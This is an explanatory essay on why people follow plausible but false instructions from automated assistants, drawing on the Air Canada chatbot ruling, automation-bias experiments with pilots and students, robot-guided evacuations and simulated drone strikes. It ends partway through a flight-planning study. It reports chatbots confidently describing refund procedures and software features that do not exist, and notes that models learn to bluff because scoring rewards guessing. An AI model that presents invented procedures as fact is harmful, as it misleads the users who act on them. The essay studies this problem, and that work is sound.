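# Why users trust plausible but false instructions from automated assistants

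## What it means to rely too much on an automated assistant

Automated assistants give people answers or directions. Examples include the monitor that warns a pilot of an engine fire, the software that checks a doctor's prescription and the chatbot on a company's website. They are often right, and people who use them often do better than people who work alone. Over-reliance happens when a person accepts a wrong answer from an assistant. Engineers and psychologists studied this in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) opens with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

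Chatbots have made false instructions much more common. A false instruction is a concrete direction or procedure that reads like a correct one but does not work, does not exist or does harm. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), outright fabrications may be getting rarer, and the damaging errors are the convincing ones.

### The Air Canada case

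Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces part of the reply from a screenshot. The chatbot wrote that travellers who had already flown could still get the reduced rate if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing the Ticket Refund Application form.

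The airline had no such procedure. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The evidence does not show whether they discussed applying after the trip. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, the return for $845.38, then applied for the refund on November 17. Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails until February 2023, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had supplied "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

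Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

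Trust here is the user's belief that the assistant's answer is right, which researchers usually measure by asking for ratings. Reliance is acting on the answer, which they measure by watching what people do. Lee and See also treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they point out that an operator may trust a machine but not use it, because time is short or engaging it takes too much effort. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, which doesn't require much trust in it. Moffatt's reliance is on record as the purchase of two airline tickets, but only Moffatt could report how much trust was behind it.

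Buying those tickets was over-reliance because the answer was wrong, yet Rivers found the same act reasonable. Both descriptions hold because they judge different things. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes the terms "outcome-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether the answer turned out to be correct, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether following the answer was a sensible policy given what the person could know. Over-reliance is an outcome-graded term, so it doesn't imply that the person was foolish. A good deal of confusion in public discussion comes from assuming that it does.

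Moffatt's mistake was also a commission error, which means doing something wrong on the assistant's advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the assistant did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error with one piece of hospital software. Participants acted on clinically incorrect alerts and overlooked prescribing errors when no alert appeared. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell dramatically, which is why hospitals want the software. Both terms come from a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, which is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring. By that definition, people use a machine's output as a substitute for looking at the other evidence. Experiments have elicited this habit in students, pilots and evacuees. It is hard to say whether Moffatt had it,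 because the decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the linked page, which was other evidence.

### How a language model comes to describe a procedure that does not exist

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, so the 90-day rule may have come from a language model or from a script that an employee got wrong. For a clear language-model case there is Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into playable scores. Adrian Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT sessions in the site's error logs. They showed ASCII tablature, a way of typing out guitar music in plain characters, which Soundslice had never supported. He puzzled over them for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there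 to hear it played. (He ended up building the feature.)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible false statements to two stages of training. A model first learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text. It rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. The paper proves that errors on such facts follow even if every sentence in the training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays appear there exactly once, one should expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to hold back, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help the score, and bluffs tend to be specific ("September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest). The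 paper's examples are dates and dissertation titles, but procedures plausibly work the same way. "Create an account, import the file, press play" is a pattern that recurs all over the web, while whether one small site accepts one file type is an isolated fact. A model can get that fact wrong and still produce instructions that follow the usual pattern, which is all the user sees.

### Accepting more and judging better

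A user who gets an answer can accept it or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, lay out the possibilities in roughly this way:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

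Relying too little on automation is also harmful. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. A user can always avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything, but that isn't good judgement.

One cell of the table is therefore not enough to judge how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, Ada accepts 90% of the right answers she sees and 70% of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Ben accepts far fewer wrong answers, but he also accepts fewer right ones, and he is barely better than Ada at telling the two apart.

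Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, shows why. Suppose every answer strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, and the user accepts whatever lies above some line. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The acceptance threshold is where the user draws the line. If H is the share of right answers accepted, F the share of wrong answers accepted, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

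d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  t = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ ("d-prime") is discrimination and t the threshold. A negative t means a user who leans towards yes.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 70% | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | 0.52 + 0.25 = 0.78 | −0.14 |

Ada and Ben tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but Ben rejects more answers of both kinds. A user with better judgment might accept 90% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

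Whether Ada or Ben does better depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 90 times in 100, Ada makes the correct call on 84 answers (81 right ones accepted, 3 wrong ones rejected) and Ben on 69. If it is right only half the time, Ben leads by 65 to 60. They draw level when it is right 60% of the time. With the 90% assistant, Ben avoids three wrong acceptances that Ada makes but rejects 18 more right answers, so his caution is better only if a wrong acceptance does more than six times the damage of a needless rejection. That is probably not true of a recipe, but it could easily be true of a drug dose. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, define over-reliance in these terms in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, as a threshold "too lenient for the stakes". Their definition describes a user's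 policy over many answers, whereas over-reliance in the four-outcome table is a single event.

Peh and colleagues also warn that a test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion. Experiments can have the same problem. A warning label that made every Ada behave like Ben would cut over-reliance from 70% to 40% and seem to succeed, even though nobody had become better at telling good answers from bad. To find out whether people have become more discerning or just more suspicious, researchers also have to measure how they respond to right answers.

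There is good evidence that people can also rely too little on AI, as Ben does, and to a much greater degree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Using the formulas above, these pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.4 and a threshold of about +0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, people lost more correct answers than they saved by sticking with their own judgement.

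So people do not always rely too much on machines. But the participants were choosing between two labels, and the figures cover cases where the AI contradicted their own view. Someone who asks a chatbot how to claim a refund usually has no alternative procedure in mind.

### When checking pays

Users do not have to accept or reject on sight. They can check, and checking costs something. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that a check would find the error if there is one (a plain probability, unrelated to d′), L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. Acting without checking costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking first costs c, plus the loss from errors that slip through, (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Subtract one from the other and the rule is to check if

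(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer would cost $400, and a check catches 80% of errors but takes $10 worth of time. The check prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $400 = $32, so it is worth making and saves $22 on average after subtracting the $10.

The rule is a simplification because it assumes that checking never leads someone to reject a correct answer and that fixing a detected error costs nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI (2026)*, which presents a formal model of a worker who can delegate tasks to an AI, includes the cost of redoing the work after an error is detected. If redoing the work costs $50, the saving before subtracting the cost of the check falls from $32 to $28, and checking still saves money overall.

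If the assistant improves and the other numbers stay the same, checking stops being worth the cost once the assistant is right about 97% of the time. At 98% the left side is $6.40, so a sensible user skips the check, and every remaining error gets through. The user isn't being lazy or gullible, because some over-reliance comes from a sound decision to trust an answer that happens to be wrong.

People seem to adjust how much they rely on an AI according to the effort and reward involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants worked through mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explaining the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance. On harder ones, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, explanations reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. They conclude that over-reliance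 is a strategic choice, which people revise when the effort or reward changes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations (2025)* reports a survey in which 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These are self-reports, and the 38% in particular deserves some doubt.

One participant in that survey described almost the whole rule, which is to check more when a wrong answer would do more harm, when personal knowledge is of less help, and when the answer seems less logical. False instructions can escape checking under the last condition because they seem logical. Applying the rule also requires the chance that this particular answer is right, which the user can only guess, partly from how the answer reads. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models phrase fabricated content as fluently and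 confidently as fact, and experiments on long explanations have found a calibration gap between how sure users are and the model's own internal confidence. Fluency also lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error. A user who checks only by rereading the reply might catch one such error in ten, which, with the numbers above, saves $4 for $10 of effort.

The person who could check an assistant's output is often not the one who would suffer from a mistake. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who passed on AI-generated content without checking it, mainly because nobody was watching for errors.

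By this rule, Moffatt should probably have opened the linked page, which would have taken about a minute. Even with only a 1% chance that the chatbot was wrong, and an 80% chance of noticing the conflict, the check would have been worth about $5 against a loss of $650.88. But a customer who is certain that an airline describes its own refund policy correctly has set p to 1, and then no check is worth even a minute. Rivers had to decide a different question, who should bear the loss, and it mattered there that Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot once for everybody.

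### Why instructions are hard to check

*The Checking Problem (2026)*, an analysis of AI in regulated firms, suggests that the effort of checking output may limit the use of these systems more than the frequency of errors does. Extracting a figure from a document is laborious but confirming it is quick, so a tool that extracts figures is worthwhile even if staff review every output. That benefit disappears when checking a decision takes nearly as much work as making it.

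Fok and Weld make a related distinction between explanations that let people verify an AI's answer and those that don't. If an AI highlights a path out of a maze, a person can trace the path to check it. But if it predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors it weighed, the person learns something about the AI but still can't tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld surveyed experiments on AI explanations and found five in which explanations clearly helped a person and an AI together do better than either did alone. In all five, the explanations let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds, but their distinction seems right.

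Most instructions are hard to check before following them. An instruction is a prediction that certain steps will produce a certain result. The steps can be clear, complete and in a sensible order while the prediction is false, and often the only test is to carry them out. Arithmetic is easier to check. The damages calculation in the tribunal's decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada, for example, contains two $10 errors. The fares Moffatt paid add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the parts of one discounted ticket add up to $464.23, not $474.23. Correct sums would have given Moffatt another $20. Anyone with a calculator can find these errors, because all the figures are on the page. Moffatt could not use arithmetic to check the chatbot's claim that there were 90 days to apply for the discount.

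Following an instruction is sometimes a good way to test it. The people ChatGPT sent to Soundslice lost a few minutes creating an account and trying an upload that failed. But a user can't tell from a failed upload whether the instruction was false, the image was poor, or the site was broken, and Holovaty complained that the false instruction made his company look bad.

When a step cannot be undone and the only way to check the answer is to spend the money, c is at least as large as L. Since (1 − p) × d can never exceed 1, under the rule the check is never worth making, however doubtful the answer. The user then needs a separate source that costs less than the trial, such as a policy page, a manual or an employee who knows. Moffatt did consult such a source by phone on November 11, and the representative's figure of $380 became the basis for the damages. By Moffatt's account, though, the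 purpose of the call was to learn how large the discount would be. As far as the evidence shows, nobody on the call raised the question of whether a traveller could claim it after flying.

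## Students, pilots and evacuees who followed false machine directives

Moffatt would have had to leave the chat window to find the correct rule. In the experiments that established automation bias as a subject of research, most participants followed false directives even though the correct information was on the same screen and they knew that information was never wrong.

### A simulated flight with a fallible aid

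In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised monitoring aid. Skitka gives the details of the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a drifting target. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events over the eight flights.

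For half of the students, the aid announced the events and recommended a response. It displayed nothing for six of the 100 events, which allowed omission errors, and gave directives that the gauges or the map contradicted for six others, which allowed commission errors. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directions, but that their other instruments were always accurate. In a questionnaire after the flights, all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate.

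Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

The students underrated the aid, which is evidence against the explanation that they followed it because they thought too highly of it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They gave these estimates after the last flight, so some of them may have trusted the aid more at the start. Still, someone who has heard that an aid makes mistakes, and comes to think that nearly one directive in five is wrong, has a good reason to check the gauge each time. The students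 who made more errors tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring. It is unclear whether they also rated it as more reliable, because Skitka's table and text contradict each other.

The students with the aid still did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the middle two are calculated from the error counts by subtraction.

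| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a false directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the others. If those rates held, the aid would have done more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. It actually failed on 12%, but the students estimated that it failed on about a third, counting both missed events and false directives. So relying on it this much made sense given its actual reliability, but not given the students' own estimates.

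Accounts of the experiment often leave out the total score. The abstract of the 1999 article leads with the finding that unaided students outperformed aided students, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said there was cause for "alarm bells" about cockpit design but did not mention that the aided students had the higher total score.

Skitka also counted responses to the correct directives, so we can calculate discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold. The aided students responded correctly to 94% of the events that the aid handled correctly and obeyed 65% of the false directives. If every correct response counts as following the aid, d′ is about 1.2 and the threshold about −1.0. The students leaned towards accepting instructions about as strongly as Ada in the invented example, but they were somewhat better than she was at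 telling correct instructions from false ones.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

Undergraduates earning course credit may not care much about a simulated gauge. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar test on professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where electronic displays replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire.

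Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. These answers count against defending the shutdown as the cautious choice, even though a real engine fire can destroy an aircraft.

Many of the pilots may not have known that they had broken their own rule. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that never appeared. A pilot who remembers a second sign of fire will think the shutdown followed the rule and has no reason to act differently next time.

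Aviation Today cites another study, which compared two kinds of checklist. 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25% of the pilots with paper checklists.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that automation has changed the skills a pilot needs, which may explain why experienced pilots did not compare the false fire message with the other displays. Early pilots judged height and distance by looking out of the window, and with experience those judgements became quick and intuitive. Modern cockpit displays are extremely reliable as long as they agree with each other, so the pilot's job is to notice when they don't. That takes deliberate comparison, which is difficult because the displays are layered and the same figure can mean different things in different modes. In Mosier's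 example, the crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg apparently entered "-33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same digits produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. The automation did not give this crew a false directive, but like the pilots who saw the false fire message, they failed to compare their displays.

### Not looking, or looking and discounting

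Skitka described two possible explanations for commission errors. People may act on the computer's directive without looking at the other evidence, or they may look at it and discount it because it comes from a simple gauge. Putting the gauge reading next to the message should help if people don't look, but it won't change much if they discount what they see. Skitka thought a remedy would be very hard to find in that second case.

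To separate the two accounts, Skitka gave students written scenarios with both the computer's message and the gauge readings, so that nobody could overlook either. In the airplane scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, whereas it would have been clearly positive if the students had favored the computer just for being a computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

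Responses averaged −0.01 in a scenario about a car with possible engine trouble (69 students) and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students). In both, one source called for action, such as stopping the car or shutting down the reactor, and the other indicated that all was well. Students leaned towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, they favoured the computer by an average of 0.36 when it recommended the shutdown, and the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges did. The preference for action was stronger when acting was safe, as with stopping the car in a good neighbourhood, or when doing nothing might release radioactivity.

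This suggests another explanation for some of the errors in the simulated flights. The false directives always required the student to act, while the gauge readings generally called for no action or a different one. The false fire message also called for action. Some of the apparent deference to computers may therefore be a preference for acting when in doubt, and the flight experiments cannot separate the two.

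Skitka concluded from the scenarios that commission errors come mainly from not looking. I would not put that much weight on the scenarios. They show that people can weigh a computer and a gauge fairly when someone lays out both and states the reliability of each, but they can't show what people do with a gauge reading they glance at in the middle of other work. The averages also hide some variety. In the airplane scenario, many students leaned moderately towards the computer and about as many towards the gauges.

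In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the software logged every check. In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first false diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the readings they needed to verify it, but the other 11 had opened them all. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not slow down.

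In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not checked all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

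The numbers are small, but discounting seems to be rare, and not looking seems to account for only about half of the errors. Most of the rest come from what Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people perform a check without taking in the result. Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. The pilots who remembered extra signs of fire also reported what would have been there if the machine had been right. In the checking rule's terms, these students put in the full effort of a check, c, but their chance of finding the error, d, was close to zero. Forcing them to open the readings would not have helped, because they had already opened them.

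### Attempts to reduce the errors

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed by having 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and obeyed as many false directives as students flying alone, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the journal version of the study. The co-pilots could not watch the gauges all the time because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

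The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who were told that they could verify the aid's directives obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false ones. Those told that they must verify them obeyed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who were also taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, obeyed 2.59, a real reduction but still 43% of the false directives. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect on either kind of error. Skitka did not report how the training affected responses to correct directives, so the students may have become more suspicious of all directives rather than better at spotting false ones.

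Results on accountability are mixed. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less bias among people who felt accountable for their performance, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on the professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

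Seeing the aid fail had a larger effect. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students received a false diagnosis at the very start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 students followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail earlier. Among students who worked through the longer sessions, the early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust recovered, these students went on opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

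### Evacuees who followed a robot

An earlier failure made no such difference in a staged evacuation at Georgia Tech, where all 26 participants followed a robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly minutes before. Paul Robinette, a research engineer at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, ran the experiment as part of his doctoral work, and *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reported the result in 2016. The robot first guided each participant to a conference room, and did this badly for half of them. While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

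GTRI reports that Robinette had expected the robot's poor performance to put people off. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the robot may have become an "authority figure". They then tested worse robots on a few more people. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In another variant, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Research & Development World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two stayed with it and three left through the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, so 11 of the other 16 must have too.

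The main experiment is weaker evidence of over-reliance than the headline result suggests. The back exit was a real exit, and smoke filled the hallway that people had come in by, so heading for the back was not absurd. Participants may also have assumed that nobody would lead them into danger in a university study. The dark room is a much clearer case of a false directive, but few participants faced it.

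In earlier computer simulations, by contrast, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to GTRI. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this type, in which people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. People facing real smoke and a real alarm may be less likely to recall how the robot performed earlier, but this is a guess, because the two settings differ in so many ways. People do seem consistently willing to follow robots outside simulations. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) reports that 95% of participants followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit after researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an unrelated task. Because the robot led them to a real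 exit, the study measures reliance rather than over-reliance.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

The evacuees had little time to think, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) could take as long as they liked to decide. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's responses were random, and it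 disagreed in half of the trials.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 students, and 67.3% in the second, with 423 people online. Accuracy on those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Over the whole task, the students' accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, half as much as on the trials with disagreement, because participants hardly ever changed an answer that the robot agreed with.

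If the students were initially as accurate on those trials as on the rest, the figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a threshold of about −0.3. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, d′ was about 0.4 and the threshold about +0.6. So both groups were similarly poor at telling good advice from bad, but the drone participants leaned towards accepting it and the others towards rejecting it. (The same calculation doesn't work for the online experiment. Switching at random 67.3% of the time would have left accuracy at about 45%, so the reported 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the finding that people were less likely to abandon correct answers.)

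People's doubt about their own answers probably explains much of the difference. The drone participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol to rely on, and their initial confidence averaged about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. Initial confidence was 66 among students who resisted the robot and 49 among those who gave in. Participants in the online experiment also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85.

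The participants had some grounds for thinking so. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process this kind of image, which was untrue, and nobody told them after a trial who had been right. By the strategy-graded standard, an unsure person who defers to a specialised machine is not unreasonable. The one clue that the robot was guessing was how often it disagreed with them. When two parties choose between two answers with independent errors, and one is right more than half the time, the other must be guessing if they disagree half the time. But few participants would be likely to work that out, and 12 trials are too few to be sure of the rate.

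The robot's appearance mattered very little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the online experiment, participants gave way to the animated humanoid 67.9% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box 65.1% of the time. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were deferring to its supposed competence and not simply obeying an authority.

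People may resist machine advice more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. However, this evidence comes from people's own explanations of their choices, which may not match what they do. The pilots who shut down an engine also gave a sensible account of how they decide.

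## Airline pilots shown a ready-made but poor flight plan

The false fire message called for one action, and other displays contradicted the message. Chatbot instructions are usually longer, and the user rarely has a gauge to check them against. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an early experiment much closer to the chatbot case. A computer proposed a complete route around bad weather, and an airline pilot decided whether to fly it.

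### One planning tool in three versions

The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each worked at a computer with two monitors. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the current weather, a one-hour forecast and the network of jet routes, which are fixed airways between named waypoints. The other listed the time, fuel and turbulence for each leg of a route. In each of four scenarios, the aircraft was already in the air with storms ahead, and the pilot had to decide what the aircraft should do.

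The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version of the software. The sketching group drew a route by clicking waypoints one at a time, and the computer worked out altitudes, arrival times and fuel. The request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic group had both tools and also saw a suggested route on the map when each scenario opened. The computer had produced this route by searching for one with no forecast turbulence or rain. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

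All three groups could open the same weather displays, so the software gave none of them better information. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, which let the researchers follow what the pilots did and did not consider.

### When the computer's plan was sound

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, had to avoid a solid line of thunderstorms that was too high to fly over. All 30 pilots went north. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early and passed fairly close to the forecast storm. Nine of the ten pilots in both the request group and the automatic group chose it. Only two of the ten sketchers did, and six stayed further north to leave more room. Four of the sketchers explored routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

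The sketchers who stayed further away talked about what would happen if the storm moved north or new thunderstorms appeared. Layton and colleagues don't treat the computer's route as a mistake, since all the northern routes were reasonable. One drawback of sketching was that two sketchers left the original route at the second opportunity instead of the first, which used more fuel.

That drawback was clearer in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. Pilots could pass the storm on either side, but there were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Only one of the 20 pilots in the other groups did so. Three of the sketchers had not opened the wind display and did not realise they would fly into a headwind.

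The computer's help was useful, though it did not make pilots more thorough. Only three pilots in the request group looked at the winds, compared with seven of the sketchers, yet nine of the request group went north. Luck may also have helped a little. The winds made north the better choice, but Smith, McCoy and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment, that the tool searched for the shortest route and that the two ways around the storm were almost equally long.

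Case 4 had no clear answer. An isolated storm near Dallas lay in the path of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The computer's northern route saved 368 pounds of fuel and three minutes compared with going south, but the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots normally pass upwind of thunderstorms. Ten of the 30 went south. One of them, in the request group, had asked the computer for a route twice and got the northern one both times. He then considered how wrong the forecast might be and decided that the southern route was worth the extra fuel. So a pilot given a finished plan can still reason about uncertainty.

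### When the computer's plan was poor

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. Pilots could go east or west, and the system automatically suggested going east.

The eastern route ran between two large, severe thunderstorms and passed extremely close to where the forecast placed an intense cell. The forecast map showed no turbulence or rain along the route, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are known to be volatile, and these two could have grown together across the gap. The software did not account for this risk because it treated the forecast as certain. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and Layton and colleagues chose this scenario, based on real weather data, to find out whether pilots would use that knowledge to reject the plan.

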